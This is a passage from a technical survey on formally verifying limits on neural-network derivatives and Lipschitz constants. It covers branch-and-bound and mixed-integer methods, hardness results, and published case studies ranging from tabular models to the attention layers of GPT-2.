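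For a smooth network, this procedure finishes unless the largest absolute derivative is exactly K. Interval bounds become as tight as needed on small enough boxes, so if the largest absolute derivative is below K, every box eventually passes. If it is above K, the absolute derivative exceeds K throughout some neighbourhood, and the interval bounds on a small enough box there prove the violation.

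A related method for smooth networks covers the region with balls instead of boxes. If a derivative has the value v at a point and changes by at most L per unit of distance, it stays below K within a distance of (K − v)/L. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) uses a Lipschitz bound on the derivative in this way to certify its sign, and hence monotonicity, for activations such as sigmoid and tanh. In the tanh example, the second-derivative bounds on the box give L = 2.70. The derivative is 0.583 at the centre, so it stays below K = 1 within a distance of 0.154. The corners are 0.141 away, so this single evaluation proves the upper limit for the whole box.

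### Splitting on neuron signs

Splitting the input region may never finish on a ReLU network. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has slope 1 everywhere, but both neurons are unstable on any interval around zero, so interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] as the range of the slope. It therefore can't prove an upper bound of 1.5, however small the interval is.

Shi and colleagues instead split on the sign of a neuron's pre-activation, which fixes the neuron's slope in each part. In this example, the second neuron is inactive where x ≥ 0, so the network's slope there is exactly 1, and it is also exactly 1 on the other side. Once the sign of every neuron's pre-activation is fixed, the derivative is constant. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2ⁿ such cases, so the procedure always finishes.

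Each split adds a linear inequality on the inputs or on earlier neurons, so the resulting parts of the input region are no longer boxes. The verifier has to use these inequalities when it bounds the remaining neurons, and it needs a linear program to discard parts that contain no input.

### The running example completed

In the running example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.6, z₂ = −x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, and the derivative is 2·H(z₁) + 2·H(z₂). Interval arithmetic gave the range [0, 4] for the derivative over the whole region, which doesn't settle whether it stays within the limit of 3.

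Splitting the region at x₁ = 0 settles the left half, because the first neuron is always inactive there. On the right half, both pre-activations range from −1.1 to 0.4, so the bound is still [0, 4]. Splitting the right half at x₂ = 0 settles it too.

| Box | z₁ | z₂ | Inactive neuron | Bound on ∂f/∂x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ in [−0.5, 0], x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.6, −0.1] | [−0.6, 0.9] | first | [0, 2] |
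| x₁ in [0, 0.5], x₂ in [−0.5, 0] | [−1.1, −0.1] | [−0.6, 0.4] | first | [0, 2] |
| x₁ in [0, 0.5], x₂ in [0, 0.5] | [−0.6, 0.4] | [−1.1, −0.1] | second | [0, 2] |

The three boxes cover the region, and every bound lies between −3 and 3, so |∂f/∂x₁| ≤ 3 throughout the region. The same boxes are enough to prove |∂f/∂x₁| ≤ K for every K down to 2, the true maximum of |∂f/∂x₁|.

Splitting on neuron signs requires only two parts. If z₁ ≥ 0, then x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.6 and z₂ is at most −0.7, so the derivative is 2. If z₁ ≤ 0, only the second neuron can contribute, so the bound is [0, 2].

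### Growth with the number of inputs

Input splitting works best with few inputs. The table shows how many boxes result from halving every side three times.

| Inputs | Boxes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 11 | 8.6 billion |
| 784 | about 10⁷⁰⁸ |

Branch and bound rarely needs all of them, as the ten boxes for the tanh network show. But if the bound is loose almost everywhere, most of the boxes need splitting.

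The number of activation patterns that can occur also depends on the number of inputs. Twenty ReLUs in one hidden layer have 1,048,576 conceivable patterns. With two inputs, each neuron switches along a line, and 20 lines cut the plane into at most 211 pieces, so at most 211 patterns occur away from the kinks. With five inputs the maximum is 21,700, and with 20 inputs every pattern can occur.

### Exact methods for piecewise linear networks

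In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis published LipMIP, which they describe as the first method to compute Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks exactly. It translates the network and its backward pass into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. For a pre-activation between l < 0 and u > 0, a standard way to link the two is

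l·(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a.

With a = 1 this forces z to be at least 0, and with a = 0 at most 0. The backward pass multiplies a by a derivative v from a later layer. If v lies between L and U, four linear inequalities make y equal to a·v:

L·a ≤ y ≤ U·a and v − U·(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ v − L·(1 − a).

The ranges l, u, L and U come from a bounding method, so tighter bounds also help an exact solver.

For the running example, the program maximises 2a₁ + 2a₂. Setting both variables to 1 would require z₁ and z₂ to be at least 0, which is impossible because their sum is −0.7. The maximum is therefore 2. If the solver lets a₁ and a₂ take any value between 0 and 1, the maximum rises to 3.125, the same as the best bound from sloped lines. Jordan and Dimakis call the corresponding relaxation of their method LipLP. It is fast and sound, but 3.125 is too high to prove K = 3 here.

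LipMIP measures distance either by the largest change in any input or by the sum of the changes. With the sum, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest absolute partial derivative, so it is at most K exactly when every partial derivative lies between −K and K. To bound only one derivative, an engineer could make that derivative the objective, but Jordan and Dimakis don't test this small change.

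Their comparison covers two kinds of networks. The digit networks have 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and each region extends 0.1 around an image. The synthetic-data networks have ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, and the region is the unit cube.

| Method | Digits: error | Digits: time | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | exact | 39 s |
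| LipLP | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| Product of weight norms | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

The exact solver's running times vary by about as much as their averages, so they are hard to predict. If the solver stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound.

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) also uses mixed-integer programming to prove that a network is monotone or to find inputs that break monotonicity. It replaces smooth activations with piecewise linear upper bounds. A violation found after this replacement may exist only in the approximation, so it needs checking on the original network.

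#### ExLipBaB

Splittgerber's ExLipBaB is a branch-and-bound method that splits on neuron states. It extends *LipBaB*, which handles only ReLU, to any continuous piecewise linear activation. One example is MaxMin, which takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value and the smaller one. ExLipBaB processes each part of the region as follows:

1. It finds the neurons whose state can still change within the part.
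2. It merges all layers before the first such neuron into one matrix, because the network is linear up to there. It multiplies the remaining layers as interval matrices.
3. It takes the largest absolute value in each entry's interval. The norm of the resulting matrix is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant in that part.
4. If the bound is too high, it splits on the first undecided neuron. The pre-activation of this neuron is still linear in the inputs, so each piece is again a polyhedron, a region with flat sides.
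5. It checks which other neurons the split has fixed.

ExLipBaB always continues with the part with the largest bound. It stops when the upper bound is within a chosen factor of the largest norm found. To check a limit on a single derivative, one could use the matching entry from step 3 instead of the norm and stop once it is clear whether the limit holds. Splittgerber does not test this variant.

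The table gives his results for Lipschitz constants over all possible inputs, with Euclidean distance, on a desktop processor.

| Data | Layer sizes | Activation | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | ReLU | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | MaxMin | 4.49 | 358 s |
| Wine quality | 11, 12, 12, 1 | ReLU | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine quality | 11, 12, 12, 1 | MaxMin | 2.79 | 2.4 s |
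| Wine quality | 11, 24, 24, 1 | ReLU | not found | over 12 hours |
| Wine quality | 11, 24, 24, 1 | MaxMin | 4.23 | 377 s |
| Bike sharing | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | ReLU | 10,802 | 10.9 hours |
| Bike sharing | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | MaxMin | not found | over 24 hours |

Network size alone doesn't predict the running time. The abalone and small wine networks are of similar size, yet with MaxMin one took about 150 times as long as the other. Shrinking the input region shortens it more reliably. On the larger wine network with MaxMin, the running time fell from 365 seconds when each input could vary by ±1 to 40 seconds at ±0.2 and 5 seconds at ±0.1. Over the same three regions, the constant fell from 4.23 to 3.61 and then 3.32.

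Exact values also reveal faulty upper bounds. On the small wine network with ReLU, the most accurate variant of LipSDP returned 1.30, although the true constant is 1.74. On the bike-sharing network it returned 5,895, although a valid bound would be at least 10,802. LipSDP is sound in theory, but Splittgerber calls the wine value implausible and reports that the algorithm did not converge properly on the bike-sharing network. A semidefinite program proves a bound only if the solver's answer satisfies the constraints, so an engineer should check that it does before accepting the bound.

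In the running example, the exact Euclidean constant is 2√2, or about 2.83. This is enough to prove K = 3 but not K = 2.5, even though the derivative never exceeds 2. A three-box interval proof is therefore stronger than the exact Euclidean constant for bounding the derivative with respect to one input.

### Complexity results

The exact methods can take exponential time, and hardness results suggest that this is unavoidable in the worst case. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is NP-hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) extended the result to every p-norm in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. The table lists these theorems and their consequences for a derivative limit.

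| Problem | Network | Difficulty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant over all inputs | ReLU, one hidden layer | NP-hard | proved by Froese and colleagues |
| The same constant within any fixed factor | ReLU, two hidden layers | NP-hard | proved by Froese and colleagues |
| Monotonicity | ReLU | co-NP-complete | proved by Wurm |
| Monotonicity | sigmoid and similar | ∀ℝ-hard | Wurm, under a condition |
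| Limit on one partial derivative over a box | ReLU | co-NP-complete | inferred |
| Limit on one partial derivative over a box | sigmoid and similar, plus a linear term | ∀ℝ-hard | inferred, under Wurm's condition |

The inference for ReLU networks is short because the proof by Froese and colleagues uses only one partial derivative. They start from a graph whose nodes have k colours and ask whether it contains k mutually connected nodes, one of each colour. They turn the graph into a network with k + 1 inputs and T = k + k(k − 1)/2 groups of neurons, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours. Each group adds at most 8T to the derivative with respect to the last input.

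If the k nodes exist, all groups contribute fully at some input, and the derivative reaches 8T². If they don't, at every input at least one group contributes nothing, and the derivative never exceeds 8T(T − 1). For k = 3, the two values are 288 and 240. A verifier that could decide whether the derivative stays within K = 8T(T − 1) would therefore solve the graph problem. The relevant inputs all lie in a box that is easy to compute from the graph, so the argument also works for a bounded region. Deciding a derivative limit is also in co-NP, because a linear program can check a violation given its activation pattern.

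Wurm shows how hardness carries over to monotonicity for other activations. The class ∀ℝ contains questions about whether a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers, and researchers believe it is larger than co-NP. His argument for sigmoid-type networks needs a building block that outputs zero everywhere exactly when the original problem has no solution, but he constructs this block only for ReLU.

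A verifier that checks two-sided limits on a partial derivative can also decide monotonicity. If B is any sound bound on |∂f/∂xᵢ|, then f is monotone in xᵢ exactly when the derivative of f − (B/2)·xᵢ with respect to xᵢ lies between −B/2 and B/2. Deciding a two-sided limit is therefore at least as hard as deciding monotonicity, provided the network may include a linear term.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant does not avoid the difficulty. Froese and colleagues add a ReLU to a network's output, which makes the result constant exactly when the original output is never positive. The new network's Lipschitz constant is zero in that case and positive otherwise, so an estimate within any fixed factor would be enough to determine whether the original output is ever positive. This suggests that even a derivative limit of K = 0 is hard to check.

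Open cases are easier to decide when the network has few inputs, but only to a degree. For a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons each, Froese and colleagues list all linear regions in about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps. The gradient is constant in each region, so listing them would also decide whether the derivatives stay within a bound. For fixed d and ℓ, the time is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows with d. Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such growth under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard it is to satisfy logical formulas. If the depth is not fixed, computing the Lipschitz constant remains NP-hard even for a constant number of inputs.

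Input-convex networks are an exception. All their weights after the first layer are non-negative, so with ReLU units, or units that output the larger of two values, the output is a convex function of the inputs. Froese and colleagues show that two linear programs per input variable are enough to find the largest absolute partial derivative over the whole input space, but their result does not cover a box. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant is harder to compute, even for these networks. With one hidden layer, computing it means maximising a norm over a zonotope. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) studies this problem. Froese and colleagues cite several independent proofs from 2026 that its difficulty, too, grows with the number of input variables.

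## Completed checks and their results

Published checks show how well verifiers perform on particular networks, rather than in the worst case that hardness results describe. The income network from the earlier sections is among the best documented.

### The income network, from property to verdict

The network has 87 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 tanh neurons each, and a single output score. Laurel and colleagues wanted to prove that the score always rises or always falls as a given feature increases, which requires the derivative to keep the same sign throughout a region.

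The check used one box for each of 100 people in the test set. Within a box, age, education level, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours all vary by the same radius in standardised units, while the other 82 inputs stay at that person's values. Each box has five derivatives to bound, so each radius yields 500 bounds. A bound that excludes zero counts as a proof that the derivative keeps the same sign throughout the box.

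The check compared interval arithmetic, ordinary zonotopes and Pasado, which adds only one error symbol for each use of the chain rule. A plot shows the number of proofs against the radius, and the accompanying text describes where each method stops working. The table converts three radii to natural units.

| Radius | Age | Hours per week | Capital gain | Proofs obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ±0.7 years | ±0.6 hours | ±370 dollars | from here on, the interval count drops sharply |
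| 0.2 | ±2.7 years | ±2.5 hours | ±1,490 dollars | up to here, zonotopes and Pasado have similar counts |
| 0.6 | ±8.2 years | ±7.4 hours | ±4,470 dollars | zonotopes have fallen to nearly zero, while Pasado's count stays high up to about here |

Above 0.6, all three methods fail for most features. On average, intervals took 0.079 seconds, zonotopes took 12 seconds and Pasado took 39 seconds.

One Pasado run takes as long as about 490 interval runs. Halving every side of a five-dimensional box gives 32 smaller boxes, so intervals with one round of splitting are still faster than Pasado. A second round gives 1,024 boxes, which take about twice as long as Pasado. Going from a radius of 0.4 to 0.05, where intervals work well, takes three rounds and up to 32,768 boxes. Pasado's extra precision is therefore worth the time on wide boxes, unless most of the smaller boxes need no further splitting.

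Laurel and colleagues don't report searching for counterexamples, so their counts don't show how many of the missing proofs are due to loose bounds and how many are due to derivatives that change sign.

### From a sign to a limit

A sign proof shows the direction of a feature's influence but not its strength. To check a limit K, a verifier can test whether each of the same 500 intervals lies between −K and K. The bounds below are made up to show how the two tests differ when K = 0.5.

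| Bound on the derivative | Constant sign | Limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0.4] | proved | proved |
| [0.1, 0.9] | proved | unknown |
| [−0.1, 0.3] | unknown | proved |
| [−0.4, 0.9] | unknown | unknown |

A feature with almost no influence has a derivative close to zero, which tends to fail the sign test but easily stays within a limit. The published counts therefore don't show how many limits the same bounds would prove. Finding that number would require rerunning the public code and saving the endpoints.

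The count also includes proofs in either direction, so a proof that the score falls as education rises would count as a success, although a fairness requirement would probably be the opposite. An engineer should decide which sign the derivative must have before running the check.

The proofs apply only to people whose inputs fall within the 100 boxes. The categorical inputs are fixed in each box, so a proof for one person may not hold for someone who differs only in occupation. One of the six numeric inputs is also fixed.

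### Sensitivities of equation solvers

A numerical solver for a differential equation starts from an initial state and repeatedly computes the next one. Automatic differentiation of the whole solver shows how the final state depends on the initial state and the parameters. Laurel and colleagues bounded such sensitivities for a chemical reaction and a climate model, and also bounded the sensitivities of a formula that prices financial options. Only the chemical model contains a neural network.

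The table gives the typical factor (geometric mean) by which the other methods' bounds were wider than Pasado's.

| Model | Settings tested | Intervals | Zonotopes | Time: intervals, zonotopes, Pasado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 512 | 60.9, from 20 settings | 1.65 | 0.12 s, 81 s, 47 s |
| Climate | 32 | 2.85 | 1.31 | 0.0044 s, 0.068 s, 0.25 s |
| Option prices | 54 | 4.03 | 2.81 | 0.0015 s, 0.01 s, 0.05 s |

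#### A reaction with a learned rate

In the chemical model, the constants k₁ and k₋₁ set the rates at which one substance turns into another and back again. Laurel and colleagues trained a network to predict the rate of change of the concentration and put it inside a Runge–Kutta solver, which evaluates the network four times per step. Sixteen steps therefore chain 64 evaluations, making the program far deeper than the network itself. In 492 of the 512 settings, interval arithmetic gave bounds wider than 10²⁰.

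In one setting, k₁ ranges from 2.95 to 3.05, k₋₁ from 2.8 to 3.2, and the two starting concentrations vary by 10% and 20%. Pasado proved that a higher k₁ lowers the concentration at all 16 steps, while ordinary zonotopes could prove this only through step 12. Pasado's gain here, the factor of 1.65 in the table, is small compared with its gains on image networks, but it was enough to prove the property at the remaining steps.

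The proof applies to the solver with the network inside it, not to the reaction. Laurel and colleagues found that the network reproduces the equation's solution almost exactly, but close values don't guarantee close derivatives. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. Extending the result to the reaction would also require a bound on the difference between the network's derivatives and the equation's.

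#### A climate model that can be checked by hand

The climate model describes the global mean temperature T by

dT/dt = (Q(1 − α) − eT⁴)/R,

where Q is the incoming sunlight, α the share reflected, e a factor for the heat radiated away, and R the heat capacity. The question is whether a warmer start always leads to a warmer end. In the main experiment, the starting temperature ranges from 275 to 400 kelvin, and e and R vary too. Pasado proved that the derivative of the temperature with respect to its starting value is positive at all 12 steps. The two older methods were not precise enough to do so.

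The reason is easier to see with the Euler method, a simpler solver that adds h·dT/dt to the temperature at each step. Each step therefore multiplies the derivative by 1 − 4heT³/R. With h = 0.025 and the ranges above, this factor is between 0.877 and 1, so after 12 steps the derivative is between 0.877¹² ≈ 0.21 and 1. It is always positive and satisfies the limit K = 1, so an error of one degree at the start causes an error of at most one degree at the end.

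Interval arithmetic can't reproduce this argument because it treats the derivative and the amount subtracted from it as independent. It therefore lowers the derivative's lower bound by 0.11 to 0.12 per step, instead of by at most 12.3% of the bound's current value. By the ninth step, the bound is below zero.

This region is wider than the application needs, since 400 kelvin is 127 °C. A proof over a region this wide could fail solely because of temperatures that do not occur in any climate.

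#### Option prices

The Black–Scholes option-pricing formula has five parameters, including the current share price and its volatility. Traders use the derivatives with respect to these parameters to judge risk. Pasado's bound lay strictly inside the zonotope bound in 263 of 270 cases, and in the remaining seven, neither bound contained the other.

The choice of region limits the practical value of this test. The time to expiry is 0.082 years, or 30 days, so the volatility is an annual figure. It is centred on 5, or 500% a year, and varies by at most 2. Most shares have volatilities well below 100%, so the proofs don't cover them.

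### Barrier functions for control

A control barrier function gives each state of a machine a number B. The states with B ≥ 0 must all be safe, and from each of them some permitted control must keep B from falling too fast. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under control u, the condition is

∇B·f + max over u of (∇B·g·u) + αB ≥ 0.

The first two terms are the fastest rate at which the control can change B. At the edge of the safe region, B is 0, so the condition requires a control that stops B from falling. For example, suppose a cart at position x can move at any velocity u from −1 to 1, and B = 1 − x². At x = 1, the derivative of B with respect to x is −2, so u = −1 raises B at a rate of 2 and moves the cart back inside.

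When B is a neural network, the condition contains all of the network's partial derivatives. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) bound these derivatives with linear functions of the state. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and treat each one separately.

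1. Bound B and the slope of every neuron above and below by linear functions.
2. Multiply the slopes backward from the last layer. Each product of two varying quantities gets McCormick bounds, and the method averages the two available lower bounds.
3. Replace the equations of motion by a linear approximation plus an interval for the error.
4. Combine everything into one linear lower bound on the left side of the condition. A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough.
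5. If the lower bound is negative somewhere, use the opposite bounds to look for a definite violation. If this also fails, cut the simplex across its longest edge and repeat.

The method proved the condition over the entire state space for all six test systems. Four of these systems have two variables, a model aircraft has three, and a cart balancing a pole has four. All the networks use tanh. The method was compared with dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers.

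| Layer sizes | Simplices examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Running time depended more on the number of simplices than on the size of the network. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per simplex and the smaller ones about 1 or 2, but total times for networks with two layers of 64 neurons ranged from 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes. The method divided the state space most finely where B or the left side of the condition is close to zero, and large simplices were enough elsewhere.

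The linear bounds on the derivatives could also be used to check whether the derivatives stay within a limit K, although Vertovec and colleagues don't report how tight these bounds are on their own. For ReLU networks, they would be no tighter than interval bounds at an unstable neuron, because the method bounds the neuron's slope by the constants 0 and 1.

These proofs cover only states inside the state space. For the cart and pole, the state space allows the pole to lean up to 30 degrees, but the safe set restricts only the cart's position. The conditions don't require B to be negative where the pole leans by 30 degrees, so they don't rule out the pole swinging past that angle. The equations also leave out the friction between the cart and its track, so a real cart may behave differently.

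### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network approximates the solution of a partial differential equation. It takes time and position as inputs and is trained to satisfy the equation at sample points. In one published comparison on a groundwater pollution equation, a classical solver took 59.83 seconds per point and such a network took 0.0027 seconds.

The usual test compares the network with a solver at a finite set of points. Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Correct Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, instead require three errors to stay within a tolerance everywhere: the error in the starting values, the error at the boundary, and the residual, which is the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the residual of a network u is

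∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x − (0.01/π)·∂²u/∂x².

Bounding each derivative separately would not prove that this is small, because the terms may cancel at every point and separate ranges don't capture that cancellation. Bounds that are linear in time and position can capture part of it.

∂-CROWN, a tool by Eiras and colleagues, computes linear bounds on a network's first and second partial derivatives. It works backward only far enough to express each layer's slopes in terms of that layer's pre-activations, then inserts linear bounds it has already computed for those pre-activations. This loses some precision, but the running time grows in proportion to the network's depth, rather than to the square of the depth as it would with full backward substitution from every layer. Eiras and colleagues applied the tool to four equations.

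A solution with a small residual can still have a large error. For the equation u′ = 10u, an approximation with the right starting value and a constant residual of 0.01 is off by about 22 at time 1, because the equation amplifies every error. Whether a tolerance is strict enough depends on the equation and has to be proved separately.

Later work reused and extended these ideas. The same team published *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* in 2024. Vertovec and colleagues adopted that paper's use of McCormick bounds for their barrier functions but removed an extra forward pass through the network. In 2026, Gründler and colleagues bounded integrals of the error rather than its largest value, which suits equations whose theory relies on such integrals.

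### Attention in pretrained transformers

All the networks so far are tiny compared with language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) studies transformers closer to that scale, with up to 355 million parameters. A transformer represents each piece of text, or token, by a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention heads set how much each token draws on the others, using weights that add up to 1.

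Researchers often describe what an attention head does after looking at single inputs. The paper tests whether the description still holds when every number in every embedding may change by up to ε. It checks three properties, none of which is a bound on a derivative: whether the same tokens keep the largest weights, whether a chosen group of tokens keeps at least a given share of the weight, and how concentrated the weights remain.

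The first-layer proofs are analytical. Earlier researchers had identified two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) as finding repeated names. With ε = 0.0005, the method proved that one head kept its main target in all 60 test sentences, but it could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. With ε = 0.002, it proved nothing for either head.

For deeper layers, the method uses the Jacobian only at a single input x₀. It replaces the preceding layers with the linear function f(x₀) + J(x₀)(x − x₀) and adds a remainder for the error. To be sound, the remainder must cover the error at every point in the region. The paper derives such a remainder from a Lipschitz bound, but in practice it uses a smaller estimate from sampling, multiplied by 1.5 or 2 for safety.

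The paper describes all its certified results as sound and reports that a search over 450 combinations of input and radius found no counterexample. By the definitions used here, however, the results for deeper layers are strong evidence rather than proofs, because they rely on a sampled remainder, which can miss a steep stretch just as sampled slopes can. On a small four-layer transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the analytical one, so a sound remainder would be at least 75 times larger. A tight bound on the Jacobian over the whole region would supply a sound remainder, but finding one remains an unsolved problem at this scale.

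The tightness of the bounds varies. In the first layer of a small test model, the bound that decides which token has the largest weight came within 0.5% of the worst value found by a search. On GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while the search found no counterexample in 90.9%, and each sample took about 45 minutes. The regions are also too small to include the replacement of a single word, because ε values from 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token.

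### The scale reached

The table puts these checks beside three from earlier sections.

| Check | Network | Inputs that vary | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income score, Pasado | 20 tanh neurons | 5 | up to about ±0.6 standard deviations | many signs proved |
| Chemical solver, Pasado | small network, evaluated 64 times | 4 | about ±2 to 20% | sign proved at all 16 steps |
| Climate solver, Pasado | none | 3 | 275 to 400 kelvin at the start | sign proved at all 12 steps |
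| Option prices, Pasado | none | 5 | share price within 10%, wide volatility | bounds only |
| Barrier functions | 128 to 512 tanh neurons | 2 to 4 | whole state space | condition proved in all six cases |
| Burgers' equation, ∂-CROWN | fully connected | 2 | all times and positions | bound on the residual |
| Digits, LipMIP | 60 ReLU neurons | 784 | ±0.1 per pixel | exact Lipschitz constant |
| Digits with haze, Pasado | over 25,000 neurons | 1 | haze up to 0.63 | very large bounds on wide ranges |
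| Rotated photographs, DeepJ | over 62,000 neurons | 1 | up to ±18 degrees | bounds of a billion or more |
| First-layer attention | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 768 per token | ±0.0005 to ±0.002 | attention properties, no derivative bound |

Checks over wide regions have given useful results only for networks with at most a few hundred neurons and at most five varying inputs. LipMIP handles 784 inputs, but only with 60 neurons and over a narrow range. Software can compute bounds for networks with tens of thousands of neurons, but over wide ranges these bounds are too large to prove a sensible limit, even when only one parameter varies.

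Singh and colleagues describe the same obstacle for verification in general. Efficient methods such as interval arithmetic and linear bound propagation could in theory run on very large models, but for large models and difficult properties their bounds are vacuous, meaning correct but too wide to prove anything. They give large language models as an example. They also blame current software, which often runs out of memory on transformers and supports only certain architectures. Better engineering can solve the memory problem, but it doesn't tighten the bounds.

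The 2026 attention results don't change this assessment for derivative bounds, because they don't bound the model's derivatives over a region. They show that sound statements are possible about the first layer of a 124-million-parameter model for very small changes to its input, but beyond that layer they depend on sampling.
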